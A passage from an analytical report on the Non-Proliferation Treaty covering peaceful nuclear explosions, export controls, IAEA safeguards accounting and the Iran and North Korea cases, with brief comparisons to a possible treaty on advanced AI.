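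American policy has followed neither reading consistently. Officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama conceded that Iran had a right to enrich. Donald Trump demanded that it stop, then said on 12 May 2026 that it could resume after a moratorium. The United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington in 2009 not to make nuclear fuel, but reserved the right to renegotiate if a neighbour got better terms. In June 2026 Sokolski expected Trump to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia that did not mention enrichment and could lead to American help with it later. Sokolski proposes that NPT members not help any more states to enrich or reprocess. That would slow the spread of these technologies, but Japan and Germany would keep capabilities denied to Egypt and Turkey, even though Article IV promises a right "without discrimination".

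### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The negotiators were much firmer about nuclear explosives. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours. A 1962 American experiment blew a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert. Brazil argued that countries without nuclear weapons should be free to develop their own explosives for such projects. Bulgaria's delegate, Kroum Christov, replied that making them was incompatible with a non-proliferation treaty, and most governments agreed. Articles I and II therefore cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons.

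In return, Article V offered non-weapon states nuclear explosions for peaceful projects, such as digging a canal. A weapon state would bring its own device and set it off under international observation, so the recipient would never control a bomb. The weapon state would charge as little as possible for the device and nothing for the research behind it.

India stayed out of the NPT. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided their help on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India could claim that it had kept its word, because a nuclear explosive for moving earth works in the same way as a nuclear weapon. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, said in 1997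 that the device had been a bomb. India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The superpowers had the same difficulty with each other. In July 1974 they agreed to limit their weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The agreement did not cover peaceful explosions, so either side could have tested a larger warhead and claimed it was for excavation. After six rounds of talks, they had found no safe way to give peaceful explosions a looser limit. The second treaty, signed in May 1976, applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each one, according to the White House's *Treaty on Underground Explosions For Peaceful Purposes (PNEs)* (1976). They also agreed to exchange data on the location, geology and yield of every blast and to allow observers on site. The aim was to prevent either side from gaining weapons data that the first agreement would have denied it,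 according to a summary in the Ford Library.

The promised benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions never arrived. Ordinary explosives were cheaper once engineers counted the cost of cleaning up the fallout. In 1995 the NPT's parties recorded that the IAEA had received no requests under Article V and that no party had an active programme. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 then banned all nuclear explosions, peaceful or not. China had wanted an exemption but won only a clause letting a future conference reconsider the matter, and any change would need consensus.

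The exception for peaceful nuclear explosions failed because a permitted device differed from a banned one only in what its builder said it was for. The exception was also easy to give up, since nobody needed it. Enrichment poses a milder version of this problem, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. But reactors need the fuel, so governments have kept the plants. Advanced AI, like enrichment, would probably be hard to give up, because its owners would have a lot of money to lose.

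### How the suppliers responded to India

Exporters had begun to coordinate before India's test. In 1971 several of them formed the Zangger Committee to agree which equipment should trigger the safeguards that Article III requires. After the test the main exporters set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Goodman dates to 1974, and in 1977 they published stricter guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to use its imports for any nuclear explosion, even one it called peaceful. It also had to accept safeguards on the imports, protect them from theft and demand the same terms from anyone it resold them to. The suppliers agreed to export enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology sparingly. They later added controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

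Developing countries have long complained that these controls violate Article IV, pointing out that the treaty does not class any peaceful technology as too sensitive to share. Goodman answers that there is little empirical evidence that the controls have caused harm, and that the United States made clear during the negotiations that Article IV would not override its export laws. He worked for the largest supplier's government, but the rejected amendments support his legal argument.

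Attempts to persuade countries to give up the right in exchange for benefits have mostly failed. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed guaranteed fuel supplies for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan and Argentina were among those unwilling to give up the option, according to Sokolski's 2010 volume. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could now buy reactors and fuel without joining the NPT. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea asked for similar treatment.

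### The disarmament complaint and the 2026 conference

Najafi also repeated an old complaint about disarmament, accusing the United States of failing to comply with Article VI for 55 years. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, the American delegate, Yeaw (2026), replied in effect that the duty falls on all five nuclear-weapon states. He blamed China for multiplying its arsenal and Russia for suspending its obligations under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which has since expired.

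The review conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 gave the five nuclear-weapon states a chance to answer the complaint. Its draft document shrank from 13 pages in the first version to 8 in the last. According to the United Nations, the cuts included calls for a successor to New START and for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, as well as the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, even while the United States, China and Russia voiced concern about one another's arsenals. Most other states kept support for the test ban treaty in the text despite American objections.

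The conference broke down over a different paragraph. The United States insisted on a line declaring that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a limited decision on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Chatham House thinks other disputes, such as those over North Korea and Ukraine, might have prevented agreement on the document anyway.

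Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, laments that the parties again failed to agree on a single substantive sentence about disarmament. That is a fair criticism of the five nuclear-weapon states, but disarmament did not cause the final deadlock. A successful conference would have adopted the weakened text. The treaty's legal duties remain in force without that text, and the next review conference is not until 2031. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes a slower danger, arguing that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked promises as separate. If the five treat disarmament as optional, states without nuclear weapons have less reason to accept new inspections or limits on enrichment.

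### Whether access brought states into the treaty

Some benefits of access are easy to measure. The IAEA's yearly spending on technical help rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, which Goodman calculates is about 50 per cent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. Donors gave extra money for projects in NPT countries as a reward for belonging to the treaty. The number of countries with nuclear power grew from six to more than 30, and the medical use of radiation spread almost everywhere.

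But these sums are small compensation for promising never to build a nuclear weapon. Divided equally among the roughly 186 parties without nuclear weapons, the 2024 spending would come to about $840,000 each. Only about two dozen of those parties have nuclear power stations. Countries could also buy the technology without joining the treaty. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology, although Brazil did not join the NPT until 1998. The suppliers did not make safeguards on all of a country's nuclear work a general condition of sale until 1992.

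Greenberg argues that most governments joined the NPT for security, and cites their official statements at the time. A country that gave up the bomb gained a matching promise from its neighbours, with inspectors to check it. This explanation suits Greenberg's case for a narrow reading of Article IV, and governments do not always state their real motives. Still, it fits the small sums and the open market better than the idea that states gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in exchange for reactors.

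Access to peaceful nuclear technology probably mattered most to industrial countries that feared losing what they already had. West Germany, Italy and their partners in Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, would not ratify the NPT until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA on inspections. They signed that agreement in 1973 and ratified the treaty in 1975. The offer of technology was a weak incentive to join, but without Article IV several of the countries most able to build a bomb might have stayed out.

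## How nuclear safeguards account for permitted material

Article III of the NPT requires the inspections that West Germany and its partners wanted settled before they ratified the treaty. It covers all peaceful nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons. Such a state must start negotiating a safeguards agreement when it joins and bring it into force within 18 months, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu. Some have taken far longer. Somalia, a party since 1970, brought its agreement into force only in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026).

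### What a safeguards agreement covers

The agreements follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. It aims to ensure timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to explosives "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Because of the words "purposes unknown", inspectors do not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb if the government cannot explain where it went.

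Full safeguards begin once uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel, so the standard agreement largely does not cover mines and ore mills. From that point the state must send the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant, keep accounts of the material, report changes and admit inspectors. The IAEA also installs cameras and seals containers so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit.

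Some countries have narrower safeguards agreements. In India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, safeguards cover only particular plants and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states offer a list of civilian plants, and the IAEA chooses which plants on it to inspect.

### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the current values and the conversion times, which estimate how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The detection goals in the last column come from a table in Sokolski's 2010 volume.

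| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Fresh fuel that mixes plutonium and uranium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

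For uranium, the quantities refer only to the uranium-235. About 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 per cent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, while it takes nearly 2 tonnes of uranium at the 4 per cent enrichment typical of reactor fuel to contain 75 kilograms. The 75-kilogram figure for low enriched uranium is higher because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further and would lose some uranium-235 in the process.

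The conversion times assume that the state has already built the workshops, practised on dummy parts and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. According to an earlier edition of the glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection times should roughly match conversion times. They do for used fuel and low enriched uranium, but not for metal. A well-prepared state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly check could finish the bomb's plutonium parts about three weeks before the next check.

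Even the monthly detection goal depends on inspectors having access. In July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). By June 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stock for nearly a year, according to an IAEA board resolution (IAEA, 2026).

Critics also think the quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms as its own significant quantity, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. In research that Sokolski commissioned, the physicist Thomas Cochran found that the IAEA's values were at least 25 per cent too high, and far more than that for a skilled designer who would accept a small explosion. Senior IAEA staff did not dispute his figures, but replied that their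 ability to detect microscopic traces of bomb material mattered more than the exact amount. Cost is another obstacle to lowering the values. Moore estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often.

### Balancing the books

Each nuclear plant has one or more material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. At least once a year, as a rule, the operator closes the books and takes stock. The IAEA calls any gap between the books and the stock material unaccounted for, or MUF:

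MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At most power reactors, the difference between the nuclear material on record and the material present should be zero. The fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them and test a few to check that they are not dummies. Any difference means that someone has made a mistake or taken material.

At plants that handle liquids, gases or powders, the difference between recorded and measured material is almost never zero. Scales and chemical tests have small errors, and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA expects a standard error in this comparison of 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel.

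One per cent is a great deal of plutonium at a large plant. A hypothetical one that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, the capacity for which Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho, would separate roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. It starts the year with 500 kilograms in stock, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 560:

MUF = 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg

Forty kilograms is five significant quantities. But the standard error is 1 per cent of 8,000 kilograms, or 80 kilograms, so a gap of 40 is ordinary. Even if nobody had stolen anything, the result would differ from zero by more than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three.

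Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they must set the threshold at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms. If the operator steals 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 per cent to 6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the operator would have to steal about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

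Balancing the accounts more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the same 1 per cent error applied to each month's 667 kilograms, the standard error would be under 7 kilograms, and the theft of 8 kilograms in one month would raise an alarm about a third of the time. An operator who took just under 700 grams a month would still be very hard to catch from the accounts, and would have enough for a bomb within a year.

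Gaps of this size have occurred. Sokolski's volume, citing a study by the physicist Edwin Lyman, reports that the IAEA could not account for 69 kilograms of plutonium at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai-mura. The operator spent two years and $100 million, and took the plant apart, to account for all but 10 kilograms. At a Japanese reprocessing plant the gap was between 59 and 206 kilograms, which the IAEA established only years later. Nobody has shown that Japan diverted any of the plutonium, and residue in the equipment is a much more likely explanation. But inspectors could not have ruled out theft using the accounting records alone.

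The IAEA does not rely on accounting records alone. An operator who wanted to steal plutonium from a reprocessing plant would also have to get it past cameras and radiation detectors. An operator who removed fuel from a reactor might replace it with dummies, or borrow fuel from another site during an inspection, so inspectors scan assemblies for radiation and sometimes arrive at short notice. Despite its errors, nuclear accounting measures a physical substance, and AI has no obvious equivalent to a kilogram of plutonium.

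### Material outside the accounts

A state can ask the IAEA to exempt limited amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. INFCIRC/153 allows exemptions for up to 1 kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment, as well as 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of heavily depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, while the limit for each raw material is a full significant quantity. The drafters could accept these higher limits because raw materials need much more processing before they can be used in a bomb. A state may also request exemptions for particular uses, such as gram quantities in measuring instruments. Safeguards apply again if the state wants to process exempted material together with safeguarded material.

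The CWC exempts small laboratories automatically, but a government has to request an exemption for nuclear material, so the IAEA at least learns that the material exists.

Countries with almost no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the standard safeguards agreement. This spares a country with a few grams in its hospitals from unnecessary inspections. But the original protocol also suspended the duty to give the IAEA a full initial report and most of the agency's right to inspect, so inspectors had to rely on a government's own claim that it qualified. The IAEA's board tightened the text in 2005, but the change applies only to countries that accept it. Saudi Arabia kept the old version while it was building a research reactor, and gave it up only in 2024. That year the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw no conclusion about 15 of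 them, all with the old protocol, according to the IAEA's summary of its findings.

The largest exception to safeguards is for submarine fuel. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy, and paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state remove material from safeguards for a permitted military use such as naval propulsion. The state must promise not to use the material for a bomb and must agree with the IAEA on how long, or in what circumstances, safeguards will stop. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

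Australia plans to use this clause for the nuclear-powered submarines it is acquiring with the United States and the United Kingdom. Their reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, and each submarine carries enough for several bombs. Inspectors could not practically board a submarine on patrol, and its owner would not want them to see the reactor's design. Australia has said that it will receive the reactors as sealed units and will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, which would make diverting the uranium difficult and conspicuous. In June 2026 it was still consulting the IAEA on the terms, according to a statement from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026).

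Australia is unlikely to build a bomb, but its arrangement will set a precedent. A government with worse intentions could cite it to withdraw uranium it had enriched itself, and inspectors would no longer be able to track material that takes only days or weeks to turn into bomb parts. An AI treaty that exempted military systems from inspection would have the same weakness.

### Iraq's hidden programme

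Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and reported nothing missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had secretly spent years and billions of dollars trying to enrich uranium, mainly with large electromagnets, a method from the American wartime bomb project that most specialists thought obsolete. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of lorries carrying the equipment.

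Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. The inspectors had no practical way to look inside, because routine inspections covered only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Iraq's accounts for that material were in order. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel, which it planned to remove between two inspections. Bombing stopped the work early in 1991.

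Iraq's nuclear declaration, like Syria's chemical declaration two decades later, was largely accurate about what it listed but left out what mattered. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The IAEA could make some of the changes under existing agreements. The rest needed new legal powers, and in May 1997 its board approved a model agreement for granting them, the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA.

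A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more to the IAEA, including uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, factories that make parts such as centrifuge tubes, and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report exports of specialised equipment and materials, such as more than 30 tonnes of very pure graphite to one country in a year. Inspectors can then look for inconsistencies and ask, for example, why a country makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant.

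Inspectors also have access to more places. They can visit any part of a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection, and they can ask to take samples elsewhere. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory checks the cloths for microscopic uranium particles, whose enrichment may reveal undeclared work. The host can use managed access to protect secrets. Unlike an OPCW challenge inspection, these visits do not require one government to accuse another.

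The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary, and governments with something to hide have the most reason not to join. At the end of June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to an IAEA report to its members. According to the European Union, Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, which would bring the total to 146. Brazil and Argentina, which have both enriched uranium, were still outside it in mid-2025, as was Egypt.

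If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work anywhere in a state that does join, it may conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, and it can then inspect some plants less often. As of its report for 2025, the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. Sokolski objects that less frequent visits give a cheating state more time. He reports that over six years in the 2000s, the IAEA's cameras blacked out for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions, and that inspectors learned of this only when they came to collect the recordings. Live data links can remove that delay where the state permits them.

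### What the inspectors get through

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 activities, collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals, and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

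That comes to more than two checks a year for each site, whereas the average industrial plant under the CWC is visited about once every 26 years. Nuclear sites are fewer, and the IAEA ties the frequency of visits to the kind and amount of material on site. It has a few hundred inspectors, who spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 38 inspectors on an average day.

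IAEA inspectors' work is growing faster than their budget. Sokolski found that the stock of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection grew more than sixfold between 1984 and 2004, while spending on safeguards roughly doubled. Madden (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, considers current conditions more financially strained than ever.

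### Whether fuel plants can be safeguarded in time

Critics worry most about a problem that more money would not fix. Sokolski's 2010 volume argues that inspectors cannot safeguard enrichment and reprocessing plants because they cannot detect a diversion early enough for anyone to stop it. A small commercial enrichment plant could make enough material for a bomb in 18 hours from slightly enriched uranium, or in 12 days from natural uranium. Turning the material into metal parts might take another week or so. Even if a camera detected the diversion within the first hour, governments would have only days to agree on a response.

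The head of the IAEA at the time conceded part of this. He accepted that once a country holds separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the IAEA has to rely on that country's continued peaceful intentions, which can change quickly.

The case for inspecting such plants anyway rests on deterrence. A government that expects other states to find out within a month knows it could face sanctions or an attack before it has more than one or two bombs. The critics' timetable also assumes the state has already built and tested everything but the nuclear parts, and it would have had to keep that work secret too. These are good reasons to keep inspectors in the plants, but the critics are right that for material this close to a bomb, even timely detection can come too late to stop the state from building one.

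Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not produce or stockpile plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In a tiered ban, that would move the most dangerous permitted work from the inspected tier to the banned tier. Such a change would come late, since Japan already holds more than 5,000 significant quantities of separated plutonium, all of it legally.

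## How Iran and North Korea used permitted nuclear work

Japan has never tried to make a bomb from its plutonium, but North Korea made its first bombs with plutonium from a reactor it had said was for peaceful purposes. It left the NPT before it tested one. Iran has stayed in the treaty, but by June 2025 it had enriched uranium most of the way to weapon grade at its declared plants.

### Breakout time

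Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb, starting from the plants and stocks it already has. For uranium, analysts usually set that amount at one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The estimate excludes the time needed to build the weapon itself, which could be months or more than a year. Analysts exclude it because a government can hide a bomb workshop much more easily than an enrichment plant.

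For uranium, breakout time depends on how many centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) a country has, how well they work, and how far it has already enriched its stock. The last factor matters more than you would expect from the percentages. The table starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are uranium-235.

| Level | Atoms left if all 7 stay | Usual estimate of the effort to reach weapon grade already spent |
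|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 1,000 | none |
| Reactor fuel (about 4%) | 175 | about three-quarters |
| 20% | 35 | about nine-tenths |
| 60% | 12 | about 99 per cent |
| Weapon grade (90%) | 8 | all |

A plant that needed 100 days to make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium would need about 25 days if it started with reactor fuel, 10 with uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and one with uranium enriched to 60 per cent. These figures exclude the time to set up each run.

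A government can shorten its breakout time in this way without breaking the NPT, which sets no limit on enrichment as long as inspectors can check the material. Some research reactors, including one in Tehran, use uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has hardly any civilian use. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

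### Iran's undeclared sites

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran: an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a plant at Arak for heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran replied that it did not yet have to declare Natanz. It had a point, because under the rule it then followed, a state did not have to send the IAEA a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

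Most countries had already accepted a stricter rule that requires them to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran accepted that rule in 2003 but later abandoned it, most recently in February 2021. The IAEA considers the rule legally binding on Iran and says Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities under full safeguards that does not apply it.

Inspectors who went to Iran in 2003 found clearer violations. Iran had secretly imported uranium and used some of it to test centrifuges. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran has always said its work is peaceful.

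Iran defended its enrichment as a right under Article IV, although governments disagree about whether the article covers making fuel. Goodman argues that the answer depends on a state's conduct. Work under safeguards is presumed peaceful, but a state that breaks its safeguards agreement loses that presumption. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The Security Council ordered it to stop enriching in 2006 and then imposed sanctions, but Iran kept building. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

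### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, it accepted numerical limits that the NPT does not contain. The American negotiators wanted to keep Iran, for ten years, at least a year away from having enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb.

| | Before the deal | Limit in the deal | Mid-June 2025 |
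|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20%, until 2014 | 3.67% for 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | about 203 kg (300 kg as uranium hexafluoride) for 15 years | 9,875 kg |
| Centrifuges | about 19,000 installed | about 6,100 installed, 5,060 of them enriching, for 10 years | total unknown to inspectors |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | at least 1 year | probably under 1 week, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency |

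At 3.67 per cent, 203 kilograms of uranium contains only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs by the IAEA's measure. To make enough for a bomb, Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium and do nearly all of the enrichment with about a quarter of its former centrifuges. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let the IAEA monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, which made it harder to equip a secret plant.

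Critics disliked the deal's expiry dates and feared Iran could still work in secret. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, his administration also objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The IAEA's reports show that Iran was still complying then. It stayed within the main limits for another year while the United States reimposed sanctions.

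In July 2019 Iran exceeded the caps on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found in November 2024 that Iran could make more weapon-grade uranium than it could three months earlier.

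By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms, which the IAEA estimated from operating records. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the limit in the deal.

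### From the 2025 strikes to the 2026 war

The IAEA reopened its investigation of Iran's past work in 2019, after pausing it while the deal was in effect, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The IAEA's findings, published on 31 May 2025, concerned four places where Iran had used or stored things it never declared. There was clear evidence of safeguards violations but none of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

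On 12 June the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and Iranian officials have said enrichment stopped. But the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was still intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. That month, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored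 some of it. Inspectors asked to check the tunnels, and Iran refused.

An agreement in Cairo in September 2025 was meant to restore inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information on the uranium. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

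The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war. American officials said it required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). Within days the two governments disagreed about inspections. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, indicated that his staff would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

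IAEA inspectors had still not visited the new Isfahan plant when the agency circulated its next report on 13 November. Iran had told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since the February attacks, the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. The agency does not know where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

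Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with much confidence, because inspectors cannot verify the size or location of its enriched uranium stock or the number of working centrifuges. The bombing probably lengthened the breakout time by wrecking the known plants. But if Iran can reach its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a small hidden plant could quickly enrich it to weapons grade.

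Iran has some reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. It complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep inspectors' findings confidential. The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and has suggested that inspectors return in gradual steps. The law supports the agency, but inspectors still need Iran's permission to enter.

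The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief has ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad. The talks had stalled by early December, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

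### North Korea's reactor

North Korea began running a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1986, a few months after joining the NPT. The reactor produced plutonium in its fuel as it ran. The government did not let inspectors in until 1992, years after the treaty's 18-month deadline for a safeguards agreement. By then it had separated some plutonium.

North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single operation in 1990. Chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it had probably produced more than it declared. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites that could show whether it had. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

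Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor and its reprocessing plant. In return it was to get fuel oil and two large power reactors less suited to making bomb material. South Korea and Japan were to bear most of the cost of about $5 billion. Inspectors monitored the freeze and kept about 8,000 used fuel rods under seal. But the agreement postponed the full inspection of North Korea's past work until construction of the new reactors was well advanced, and nobody ever finished them.

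In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment as well, and fuel oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. It then separated the plutonium in the stored rods, which was enough for several bombs. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October that year.

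### Leaving under Article X

A state leaving under Article X must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. No court or vote can overrule its judgement that those reasons are serious enough.

North Korea claimed it had to wait only one more day, because 89 days of its withdrawal notice had already passed in 1993. Other governments disputed this, and the parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT, so a state that leaves can end the inspections and keep the plants it built as a member.

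Sokolski and Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, proposed in 2009 that a state should have to return or stop using any nuclear technology it had imported as a member before it could leave the treaty. They wanted governments to insist that North Korea was still bound by the treaty, and to warn Iran that the same would apply to its Russian-built power station at Bushehr.

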